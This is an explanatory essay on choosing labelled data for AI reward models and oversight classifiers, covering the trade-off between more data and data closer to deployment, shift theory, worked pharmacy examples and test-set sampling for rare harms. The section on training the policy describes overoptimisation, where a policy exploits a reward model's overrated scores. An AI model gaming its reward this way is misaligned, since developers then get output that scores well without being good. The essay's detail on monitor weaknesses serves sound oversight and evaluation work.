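# Choosing training data for reward models and oversight classifiers: more data or data closer to deployment

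## Reward models, oversight classifiers and where their training data comes from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs so that developers can train the system to produce higher-scoring ones. An oversight classifier reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags those of a specified kind, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Developers train both on labelled examples. To label an example, a person or another AI model records which of two responses is better, or whether a message is harmful. The trained model then judges far more unlabelled cases.

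The deployment distribution of a reward model or oversight classifier is the mix of cases it will have to judge in use. Labelled examples drawn from that mix are called target data. They tend to be scarce because the product may not have launched yet, harmful cases may be rare, and competent judges cost money. Labelled examples from anywhere else are called source data. They are usually cheaper and more plentiful, but they differ from deployment in ways that may or may not matter. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much of each to buy.

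### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A typical training example consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the response a judge preferred. The developer takes an existing language model and adds a small output layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score. To connect scores with preferences, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B as

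P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, derives the loss for a single comparison from it:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss, which means finding the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable.

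For example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the reward model scores a short, precise answer 1.2 and a long, vague one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model puts the probability that a judge prefers the short answer at σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the judge did prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the judge preferred the vague one, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and the gradient with respect to the score difference is a little over twice as large in magnitude (0.69 against 0.31). A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on every comparison, which is a useful baseline for reading published results.

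Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 means little by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences and notes that the data don't fully determine the result outside the cases they cover. Suppose the longer response is also the more accurate one in every labelled pair. A model that scores length and a model that scores accuracy then fit the data equally well, and their rankings differ only when a long answer is wrong.

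The labels are annotators' judgments, not facts like the answer to a sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under instructions and time pressure, that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that some reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The preferred response only has to be better than the alternative in the annotator's view, so both may be bad.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys reward models that learn from a correct-or-incorrect mark on each solution and others that learn to predict a numerical rating. The first kind, called outcome reward models, is common in mathematics.

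### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is the model that developers train to get high scores from the reward model. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats many times.

Most developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. Lambert calls it the most popular such restraint in use as of 2026, and derives the policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty. Its probability for a response is proportional to

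(starting probability) × e^(score / β).

If the starting policy in the rice example gives the short answer 10% of the time and the vague one 90%, the short answer rises to about 20% with β = 1, 86% with β = 0.2 and 99.7% with β = 0.1. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point, so even a modest difference in score can make it give the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

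The arithmetic is the same if the 0.8 advantage is a mistake. A response that the starting policy rarely gave, and that annotators therefore rarely saw, can become the usual response because the reward model overrates it. If training continues, the score keeps rising while true quality stops improving or declines, which is known as overoptimisation. A reward model's deployment distribution therefore shifts during training, partly because of the model's own scores.

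The amount of data in this pipeline has grown. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the predecessor to OpenAI's ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts, while the preference stage of Tülu 3, an open training recipe, used about a million pairs. Developers now often replace the reward model with an automatic check for problems with checkable answers, though recipes such as DeepSeek R1's still use reward models for general preferences.

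### Three forms of oversight classifier

A prompted language model is the form of classifier that needs the fewest labels. The developer writes the rules, and a general model reads them together with the message and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced open models built for this, which interpret a developer's own policy each time they run. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) followed with ready-made rules written as prompts. Developers still need labels to check the verdicts. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform these models, which also take considerable time and computing power to run.

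A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples, often thousands or more, to separate two classes. The labels don't have to come from people. For example, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku on synthetic data generated from a written constitution, a set of rules about weapons-related content.

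An activation probe is a much simpler and smaller classifier, sometimes only a weighted sum. Its inputs are a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at every layer as it processes a text. Since the monitored model has to compute these anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a system that uses probes to spot cyber misuse of Google's models and sends uncertain cases to a prompted language model. A probe needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples, though it may need only a few examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic messages and found that as few as 32 labelled samples from the deployment setting improved them significantly. *Activation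 Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results with very few positive examples when negative ones are abundant, but one of its main tests was spam, an easy concept for current models.

Probes and fine-tuned classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate, the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses, but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of low-stakes messages, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. They judged the probe too weak at that threshold for a monitor that acts on users directly, but usable at a looser threshold as a first filter before a more compute-intensive check.

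Choosing the threshold also takes data. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic when it ran silently.

### Where the labels come from

The usual sources differ in price and in how closely they resemble deployment.

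- Public preference sets cost nothing to download. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer line as the largest recent sets of human preferences. Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, has also released data. The prompts come from someone else's users and the responses from someone else's models, so for most products these sets are far from deployment on both counts.

- Synthetic examples, for which a language model writes the case, the label or both, are cheap at any scale. Their distance from deployment is hard to judge by eye. When McKenzie and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results leaned on telltale words, and they had to redesign the process and filter its output. Quantity may not compensate: Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, got a better reward model from 45,000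 human labels than from 110,000 labels by Google's Gemini 3 Flash when every example counted equally.

- Red-team transcripts record people trying to defeat a safeguard on the developer's behalf. They are expensive, and successes are rare: in one exercise by Cunningham and colleagues, some 695,000 queries exposed 13 serious vulnerabilities. The transcripts come close to what a determined attacker might do, but contain little of what ordinary users do.

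- Production traffic is the deployment distribution itself, at least for the weeks in which the developer collected it. Gathering it is cheap. Labelling it, and protecting the people in it, is not; Kramár and colleagues used user traffic with personal information removed, and used it as a source of harmless examples. For reward models, a product can ask users to choose between two answers or to press a thumbs-up button, which yields cheap but noisy labels.

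- Expert-labelled cases are close to deployment in the quality of the judgement, even where the prompts come from elsewhere. Prices are mostly private. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data, expert or not, at about $500,000. shubhamg, in *Notes on RLHF*, a reader's notes on Lambert's book, gives $1 to $10 or more per prompt.

- Samples from the current policy cost little to generate, but somebody still has to label them, and they age as the policy changes. Such on-policy data, as opposed to off-policy responses from other models, earlier versions or people, shows a reward model the kind of text that it will actually score. Lambert considers this particularly important for effective training, though in practice developers stretch the term to cover responses from any recent model in the same family.

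Training data can therefore be close to deployment in its prompts, its responses or its labels, and a source may be close in one and far off in another. For example, a dataset might pair responses from the current policy with prompts that no customer would type.

### Three ways in which data can differ from deployment

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. For reward models, Liu and colleagues report that performance can degrade when questions come from a new field or level of difficulty, or when the reasoning has a different format. A correct proof in a new format is still correct, but the training data contained nothing like it. For classifiers, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, where a harmful request may occupy a small part of the text. Training directly on long inputs raised training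 costs more than tenfold.

Under concept shift, the input stays the same but the correct label changes. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, lists preference drift during and after labelling among the problems with preference data. Annotators who favoured thorough answers last year may favour brief ones now, in which case last year's comparisons train a reward model on outdated preferences. For a classifier, the usual cause is a change in the rules. If a company decides to allow questions about lock-picking, its earlier "harmful" labels on those questions become wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that such an update usually means retraining a traditional classifier, whereas with a prompted one the developer edits the text of the rules.

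The proportion of harmful cases can also change, even if harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on sets that were half high-stakes and half low-stakes. On 2,000 such messages, their best probe, set to a 1% false positive rate, would raise 430 correct flags and 10 false ones. If only one message in 1,000 were high-stakes, the same probe with the same error rates would raise 43 correct flags and 999 false ones among 100,000 messages, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

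An outcome reward model has the same problem when the policy improves. Suppose 30% of the solutions in its training data were correct and the current policy gets 80% right. The odds that a solution is correct are then about nine times higher than in the training data, so a solution that the model rates at 50% has about a 90% chance of being correct. The ranking of solutions doesn't change, but any rule that relies on the probability itself goes wrong.

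Developers can cause this shift themselves by pooling data sources. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studies a different kind of detector, one for network intrusions. It reports an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) after training on synthetic data alone. Adding real data without controlling the class proportions lowered the score to 0.87.

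Real gaps often mix these kinds. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on 155,577 comparisons by Arena's visitors and tested it on science, mathematics and coding questions labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checkers. The average loss was 0.663, slightly below the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer the same score. Both the questions and the way answers were judged differed from the training data, and the figure does not separate the two effects.

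### Ten thousand labels or one hundred

Suppose a company is building an assistant for pharmacists and has $10,000 to spend on comparisons to train its reward model. It can buy 10,000 comparisons at $1 each from members of the public, who judge pairs of answers to general health questions. Or it can buy 100 comparisons at $100 each from pharmacists, who judge pairs of answers to questions from its own trial users.

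One thing the reward model has to learn is how often the more cautious answer should win. If the public prefers that answer 40% of the time and pharmacists prefer it 60%, the large set of public labels will put the figure at 40%, give or take one percentage point, which is twenty points too low. The small set of pharmacist labels will put it at about 60%, give or take ten points. The pharmacists' labels are the better purchase in this case. If the gap were two points instead of twenty, the public's labels would be better, but the company does not know the gap before it buys.

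The 100 real labels look less useful if the company also wants a classifier for attempts to obtain drugs illegally. If one conversation in 1,000 is such an attempt, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. The company would have to search for suspicious conversations, and the sample would then no longer match the traffic the classifier will run on.

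## When more data beats closer data: bias and variance

The pharmacy company's choice between 10,000 public comparisons and 100 from pharmacists depended on how far apart the two groups' preferences were. The simplest version of this problem, estimating a single average from two datasets, has an exact solution. It tells us how many expensive examples the cheap data is worth, and much of the theory for trained models has the same structure.

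### Estimating one average

Suppose a developer wants to estimate an average over the deployment distribution, such as how often the more cautious of two answers should win. The developer has m target examples and n source examples. Each example equals the average of its distribution plus noise with variance s², and the two averages differ by a gap D.

The usual measure of an estimate's quality is its mean squared error, which is its variance plus its squared bias. The mean of the target examples has no bias, so its error is s²/m. The mean of the source examples has variance s²/n and bias D, so its error is s²/n + D². Collecting more source examples reduces s²/n but not D².

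The developer can also mix the two means, with weight w on the target mean and 1 − w on the source mean. The mixture has bias (1 − w)D, and its error is

E(w) = w² s²/m + (1 − w)² (s²/n + D²).

At the best weight, the derivative with respect to w is zero, so w s²/m = (1 − w)(s²/n + D²). Solving for w gives

w* = (s²/n + D²) / (s²/m + s²/n + D²).

Putting w* back into the formula gives an error of w* × s²/m. Since w* is below 1, the best mixture has a lower error than target data alone, whatever the gap, provided that the developer knows D. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derived these expressions with a problem at Google in mind. The company had a small panel of consumers chosen by probability sampling and a potentially much larger panel of volunteers.

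With s² = 1, m = 100 and n = 10,000, the errors are as follows.

| Estimate | D = 0.2 | D = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Target data alone | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Source data alone | 0.0401 | 0.0026 |
| Naive pooling (every example counts equally) | 0.0393 | 0.0025 |
| Best mixture | 0.0080 (w = 0.80) | 0.0021 (w = 0.21) |

At the larger gap, 10,000 source examples give four times the error of 100 target examples. Pooling the two sets barely helps, because target examples make up only 1% of the pool. The best mixture weights each target example about 400 times as heavily as each source example. At the smaller gap, the source data give much lower error than the target data, but the best mixture still weights each target example about 26 times as heavily as each source example.

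Naive pooling beats target data alone when D² is below s²/m + s²/n, and source data alone beat target data alone when D² is below s²/m − s²/n. If n is much larger than m, both conditions are approximately that the gap D is smaller than s/√m, the standard error of the target mean, which is 0.1 in this example.

### The most that source data can be worth

The reciprocal of the best mixture's error is a sum of two parts, m/s² from the target data and 1/(s²/n + D²) from the source data. The source data therefore reduce the error exactly as much as

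s² / (D² + s²/n)

additional target examples would. As n grows without limit, this rises towards s²/D² and never exceeds it. Unlimited source data are worth 25 target examples at D = 0.2 and 400 at D = 0.05.

Most of that value comes from the first source examples. It reaches half of the ceiling when n equals s²/D², and 90% when n is nine times as large. At D = 0.2, the first 225 source examples are worth 22.5 target examples, and the next million add less than 2.5 more.

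For the pharmacy company, the noise variance of a single yes-or-no label is about 0.24. If the public and the pharmacists differ by twenty percentage points, the ceiling is 0.24/0.2² = 6, so public comparisons can replace at most six pharmacist comparisons, worth $600, however many the company collects. If they differ by two points, the ceiling is about 600 pharmacist comparisons, worth $60,000, and the 10,000 public comparisons already replace about 566 of them.

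Chen and colleagues point out that source data add a number of examples to the target set rather than multiplying its size, so an extra 25 examples matter to a developer who has 100 but barely help one who has 10,000. In some of their applications, the most meaningful gains came when they divided the data into groups of consumers, each with few observations of its own. The same reasoning suggests that a developer may do well to borrow source data only for the categories of request that have few target labels.

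### From one average to a trained model

A reward model or classifier has many parameters, and its error does not split so neatly. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, studied what happens when training applies the weight w to the average loss on the target examples and 1 − w to the average loss on the source examples. They found that an approximate formula predicts the result well. In this section's notation, it is

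excess error ≈ (1 − w)² F + [w² T^(1/β) + (1 − w)² S^(1/β)]^β.

Excess error is error above the lowest achievable level. T is the excess error of a model trained on the target data alone. F is the excess error that would remain after training on unlimited source data, and S is how much the excess error of the actual source-trained model exceeds F. The exponent β describes how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows. When β = 1, the formula becomes the one for a single average, with F in place of D².

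Jain and colleagues tested the formula on several pairs of datasets. One pair used IMDB film reviews as the target and Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the source. Another used gene-expression data from female cancer patients as the target and the same kind of data from male patients as the source. Combining the datasets with a well-chosen weight gave lower error than using either alone, but weighting them equally could make the model worse as more source data was added. The formula even held for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two image collections with no images or categories in common.

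A developer could use this before buying a lot of source data, by training models on small source samples of increasing size, testing each on target data, and extrapolating the error curve to see where it levels off. That level is the error that more source data cannot remove. Both this method and choosing the weight by experiment need a good target test set. For the film reviews, Jain and colleagues set aside 10,000 target examples for validation, far more than a developer with 100 expert labels has.

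An older result gives a guarantee instead of a fitted curve. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error of a yes-or-no classifier trained on a weighted mixture. With constants and logarithms gathered into a factor c, and a small sampling term left out, it holds with high probability that

target error ≤ best target error + c √(d (w²/m + (1 − w)²/n)) + 2(1 − w)(Δ/2 + λ).

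The best target error is the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen kind could reach on the target. The middle term accounts for the error from having a finite sample. Its square root contains the variance of a weighted average, multiplied by the VC dimension, d. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which classifiers of this kind can produce every possible labelling. It measures how flexible the classifiers are, and more flexible classifiers need more data.

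The last term accounts for the error that using source data can add, and it has two parts. One part, Δ, measures how much the source and target inputs differ. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the chosen kind, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. Estimating Δ requires no labels. In their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The harder that task is, the closer the two sets are, although the approximation can understate Δ.

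The other part, λ, concerns the labels. It is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier can achieve. If the two sets of annotators follow incompatible rules, no classifier can fit both sets of labels, and λ is large. Measuring λ takes many target labels, and a developer who had those would have little need for source data. Ben-David and colleagues ignored λ in their experiments on product reviews. Reviews of different products use very different vocabularies, but a single classifier that gave positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative ones would probably work well for every product. A developer can't assume that a single classifier would work as well across different sets of paired answers to medical questions.

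Unlike w*, the weight that minimizes this limit excludes source data entirely once the target set is large enough. This is because a small weight v on source data adds only v²D² to the squared error of an average, whereas the penalty in Ben-David and colleagues' limit is proportional to v. In their illustration, with d = 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples, beyond which they advise ignoring even an infinite supply of source data.

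The limit is far too loose to predict actual error rates with realistic amounts of data, so these thresholds are not forecasts. It is more useful as a guide to how error changes with the amount of target data and the distance of the source data. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise positive and negative reviews of clothing on Amazon, adding reviews of other products to the training data. Error was higher when those products were more distant from clothing, and the best weight on the clothing reviews rose with their number. The weight that minimized their approximation of the limit also gave low error in the tests.

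### How many sources to admit

Developers usually have more than two sources to choose from. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, considered a developer who ranks its sources by distance from the target, pools the nearest k of them with every example counted equally, and has to choose k. In their basic model, the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and the sources differ in their labels. The distance εᵢ of source i is the share of cases on which its labels disagree with the target's. For yes-or-no classification, they proved that with high probability

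target error ≤ best target error + 2 × (average εᵢ over the pooled examples) + (a term that shrinks roughly as √(d/N)),

where N is the number of pooled examples. Admitting another source raises the average distance and lowers the last term. The best k is the one at which their sum is smallest.

Suppose the pharmacy company wants to estimate a single average. It has 100 labels from pharmacists, 900 from pharmacy students, whose average is 3 points off, and 9,000 from the public, whose average is 15 points off in the same direction. If each label has a noise variance of 0.25, the typical error is 5.0 points with the pharmacists' labels alone, 3.1 points with the students' labels added, and 13.8 points with the public's labels added as well. The company should therefore use the labels from the pharmacists and students and leave out those from the public.

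Crammer and colleagues simulated 30 related classification tasks with an average of only eight labelled examples each. As they added data from more distant tasks, the test error first fell and then rose. Once they had reduced the constants in their formula, it predicted the turning point quite well but still predicted the error itself poorly. A developer with estimates of the distances between tasks can apply the formula before buying any data, because it doesn't require training a model for each possible number of tasks.

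Measuring those distances also takes labels, but not many. If two groups of annotators label the same cases, about 185 cases are enough to estimate how often the groups disagree to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 740 are enough to estimate it to within five. These numbers do not grow with the size of the model, whereas the number of examples needed for training generally does.

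Ranking sources one at a time can miss a good combination. Ben-David and colleagues proved a second multi-source result that uses the distance between the target and the weighted mixture of sources. For example, coding questions and casual conversations may each be far from a general assistant's traffic, while a blend of the two is close.

### When distance does no lasting harm

The gap D in the first calculation is permanent by assumption, but a difference in inputs need not produce a permanent gap. Under covariate shift, the inputs differ but the right label for each input stays the same, so a model that can represent the true labelling rule may learn it from source inputs and apply it to target inputs. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that ordinary unweighted training is best in large samples if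 the model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the true rule. If the model is misspecified, it is better to weight the examples by how common their inputs are in deployment.

In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) gives a short proof of the main idea. On any single input, a model's expected log loss equals that of the true rule plus a KL divergence, which is never negative. The true rule therefore has the lowest expected loss on every input, so it stays the best choice however common or rare each input is.

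Suppose the quality of an answer depends on its length as 6x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 300 words and then falls. The source answers are spread evenly between 0 and 400 words, and the policy now writes answers of 400 to 600 words. A linear reward model fitted to the source answers will give scores of about 2x + 2.7, however many examples it has. It will score a 600-word answer at 14.7 and a 400-word one at 10.7, although their true qualities are 0 and 8. A quadratic model will recover the true formula from the same data, with an error that shrinks as examples accumulate.

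Distance still has a price for the second model. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, showed that the excess error on the target then shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information a typical source or target input gives about each model parameter. The trace, Tr, is large when the target depends on parameters about which the source gives little information. In a linear regression with ten coefficients and inputs of unit variance, moving the centre of the target inputs a distance of 10 from the source's raises the trace from 10 to 110. Each source example is then worth roughly one eleventh of a target example. Adding source examples still keeps reducing the error, so enough cheap source data will eventually make up for the distance.

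The argument therefore applies only when the gap is of this kind. It doesn't apply when the labels differ between source and target, because more source examples then make the model learn the wrong rule more precisely. It also doesn't apply when the source leaves out part of the target. If every source example is in English, for instance, the data contain no information about the parameters that matter only for Polish, so I_S has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

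Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena comparisons. More data of the same kind might have helped if the comparisons differed from the test only in their questions. If Arena's visitors judge by different standards than experts do, the ceiling limits how much more of that data can help.

Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models bring practice closer to the favourable case, because a model with enough parameters can represent almost any rule. This is a good reason to worry less about models that are too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve. But their theorem also assumes that a single setting of the parameters fits the data best, and large networks typically have many that fit equally well. The earlier reward model that could learn either length or accuracy is an example. It can represent the right rule, but both rules fit the source data equally well. Ge and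 colleagues also cite work on a more flexible family of models for which plain training on source data is provably not the best method.

Pretraining also changes how many labels a developer needs. A pretrained model already represents much of what matters in a text, so it may learn a new distinction from few examples. This is consistent with McKenzie and colleagues' finding that 32 deployment samples significantly improved their activation probes. Needing fewer examples is like having a smaller s² in the formula for an average, which lowers the ceiling s²/D² and favours closer data. But a pretrained model may also represent a question about ibuprofen in much the same way whether it comes from a web forum or a pharmacist's chat window. The effective distance is then smaller, which favours the forum data. Which effect is larger probably varies from task to task. Pretraining doesn't help where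 the labels conflict, because a better model will only reproduce the public's preferences more accurately.

### Working with an unknown gap

All of the advice so far requires a value for D, or for the corresponding distance. The obvious estimate is the source mean minus the target mean, but its variance is s²/m + s²/n, which is larger than the variance of the target mean. As Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, estimating the gap from two independent samples is therefore at least as hard as estimating the target quantity itself.

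In the running example, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.1. If the true gap is 0.05, the estimate will usually fall between −0.15 and 0.25, and the developer can't tell whether pooling would cut the error to a quarter or multiply it several times. The variance of the estimated gap, s²/m + s²/n, is also the value of D² at which naive pooling stops reducing the error, so near that break-even point the gap is always about as large as its standard error.

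Pooling the data unless a test finds a difference can give a worse estimate than using the target data alone. At D = 0.2, a conventional test at the 5% level would miss the gap about half the time, and each time the developer would use a pooled estimate with four times the expected squared error of the target-only estimate. Chen and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing the weight from the data, using 100 target and 1,000 source examples. When each method was judged at the gap where its error was largest, testing did worst, and putting the estimated gap into the formula for w* did best.

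Oberst and colleagues also favour this plug-in method. They compared it with four more elaborate methods in simulations, and in every setting it tolerated a larger gap than the others before becoming worse than target data alone. With 1,000 examples of each kind and s² = 1, it helped up to a gap of about 0.06. Most of the methods did worst at gaps between 0.10 and 0.15, which are large enough to do damage but still hard to detect. When estimating a single average, no method can beat target data alone at every possible gap, so a developer who uses source data is always relying on the gap being small.

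Having both groups label the same cases can give a more precise estimate of how much their judgements differ. Suppose the public and the pharmacists judge the same 100 pairs of answers and disagree on six, with the pharmacists choosing the more cautious answer in four of those and the public in two. The estimated gap in how often they choose the cautious answer is two percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4 points. If the company compared 100 pharmacist labels with 10,000 public labels on different cases, the standard error would be 4.9 points. Using the same cases cancels much of the noise because the groups agree on most of them, and the extra public labels cost only $1 each. However, the comparison measures only differences in judgement, not whether the public dataset contains the questions that pharmacists' customers will ask.

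### Rare harms and average error

Mean squared error and overall accuracy weight each kind of case by how common it is, so they are usually the wrong measures for an oversight classifier. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

The same problem distorts the value of source data. Suppose the source annotators approve responses 2 points too often on ordinary requests, and 50 points too often on a dangerous kind that makes up one request in 1,000. Averaged over all traffic, the squared gap is

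0.999 × 0.02² + 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00065.

With a noise variance of 0.25, unlimited source data would appear to be as useful as about 385 target examples. For the dangerous requests alone, it is only as useful as 0.25/0.5² = 1 target example. A developer that chose its mixture by average error would rely heavily on labels that are badly wrong for the requests the classifier is meant to catch.

Averages can also make useful source data look worthless. A set of red-team transcripts in which half the messages are attacks is easy to tell apart from ordinary traffic, so its measured distance will be large. In their illustration, Ben-David and colleagues would ignore the source data once there are more than 3,130 target examples. But if one message in 1,000 is an attack, 3,130 target examples would contain about three attacks, and the red-team transcripts may be nearly all the developer has for learning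 what attacks look like.

Some of the more encouraging theory has this weakness too. When a model has several parameters, some ways of borrowing from source data reduce the total error however large the gap is, even though the developer has to estimate the gap. Chen and colleagues proved such a result for linear regressions with at least five coefficients. Jain and colleagues found a benefit even from unrelated source data, which they attribute to the same effect, known as Stein's paradox. But Oberst and colleagues note that the guarantee for the total error doesn't extend to any particular component, so the estimate for a rare harm can get worse while the total improves. A developer who cares about that harm has to measure its false negative rate separately, at a fixed false positive rate, and judge each data source by its effect on the false negative rate.

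## Describing the deployment distribution and testing against it

A developer needs labelled cases from deployment to measure how often a reward model or classifier will be wrong in use, and should therefore buy test labels first. A test set usually costs less than a training set, and it lets the developer judge every later purchase on the same cases.

### Listing the cases

The developer first lists the types of request the model will judge, the languages and lengths, which model writes the responses, and who has a reason to evade the check. Suppose that in the pharmacy company's trial logs, 15% of conversations are in Polish or Spanish, 5% include a pasted medical record, and a few users pose as doctors to try to get opioids. Short English questions from a public forum include none of these cases. A company without logs can start with data from a similar product or with conversations in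 which staff play customers, then correct the list after launch.

For a reward model, the list depends on how the developer uses the model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that during policy training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. The developer chooses those prompts and can sample those responses before the product has any users. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a user's prompt and the reward model picks one, so the relevant prompts are those of real users.

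### Two test sets

The developer then draws two samples. A uniform random sample of traffic gives the false positive rate and the error on ordinary cases. A separate sample of rare or high-stakes cases, such as drug-seeking attempts or questions about overdoses, gives the false negative rate. Merging the two would produce an error rate for a mix of cases that doesn't occur in deployment.

A reward model's test set should mostly contain pairs of responses that the current policy wrote to the same prompt. In *RewardBench 2*, a public test of reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models tend to favour text from the language model they were built on. They also found that reward models are worse at spotting mistakes a model makes naturally than mistakes it makes on instruction, so a test set of planted errors will make a reward model look better than it is.

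Neither sample may appear in the training data, and neither may near-copies of its examples. Splitting the data by user rather than by message prevents one person's repeated question from appearing in both the training and test data. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Setting aside part of each sample until the end also helps, because a developer who tries twenty data mixtures on the same test cases will tend to pick one that scored well by chance.

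### How many cases

If a classifier's false positive rate is p, the chance that it produces no false positives in n harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A test with no false positives in n harmless cases therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no false positives.

A test of 3,000 cases is the minimum, and good classifiers often fail it because it allows no false alarms. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would pass 74% of the time. With 10,000 cases, the developer can allow four false alarms and still conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. The classifier with a rate of 0.01% would pass this larger test more than 99% of the time.

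Estimating a classifier's false negative rate requires a sample of harmful messages. If the classifier misses 20 out of 100, its true false negative rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample has to contain about a million messages to include 100 harmful ones, and reading them at ten seconds each would take nearly 2,800 hours.

Rare outputs of a language model pose the same problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports that estimating the probability of a one-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. A second model, chosen to produce the harmful output more often, writes the responses. Each response is weighted by its probability under the original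 model divided by its probability under the second one. This works because a language model assigns a probability to every text. The developer doesn't know the probability of a user's message, so they need another way to find rare messages.

### Sampling unevenly and reweighting

Stratified sampling means dividing the traffic into groups and labeling a larger share of the groups that matter most. Suppose the pharmacy company has a million messages, and about one in 1,000 is harmful. A rough screen, such as a keyword list or a prompted language model, marks 10,000 of the million as suspicious. The company labels 11,000 messages and runs its classifier on them.

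| | Suspicious | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in traffic | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Messages labelled | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight of each label | 10 | 99 |
| Harmful messages found | 80 | 2 |
| Harmful messages the classifier missed | 8 | 2 |

Each labelled message's weight is the number of messages in its group divided by the number labelled in that group. The classifier missed 10 of the 82 harmful messages labelled, or 12%. It missed 8 of the 80 with a weight of 10 and both of those with a weight of 99. The weighted estimate is therefore 8 × 10 + 2 × 99 = 278 missed out of 80 × 10 + 2 × 99 = 998, or 28%. The company found 82 harmful messages, while a random sample of the same size would have contained about 11.

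The estimate is still fragile, because two messages account for most of the misses. If the company had found only one missed message outside the suspicious group, the estimate would have been 20%, and with three it would have been 34%. If harmful messages were ten times rarer, the 10,000 labels outside the suspicious group would probably include none. The 3/n rule would then give an upper bound of 297 harmful messages there, compared with about 80 in the suspicious group. The company would know how well its classifier does on attacks that the screen can find, but very little about how it does on the rest.

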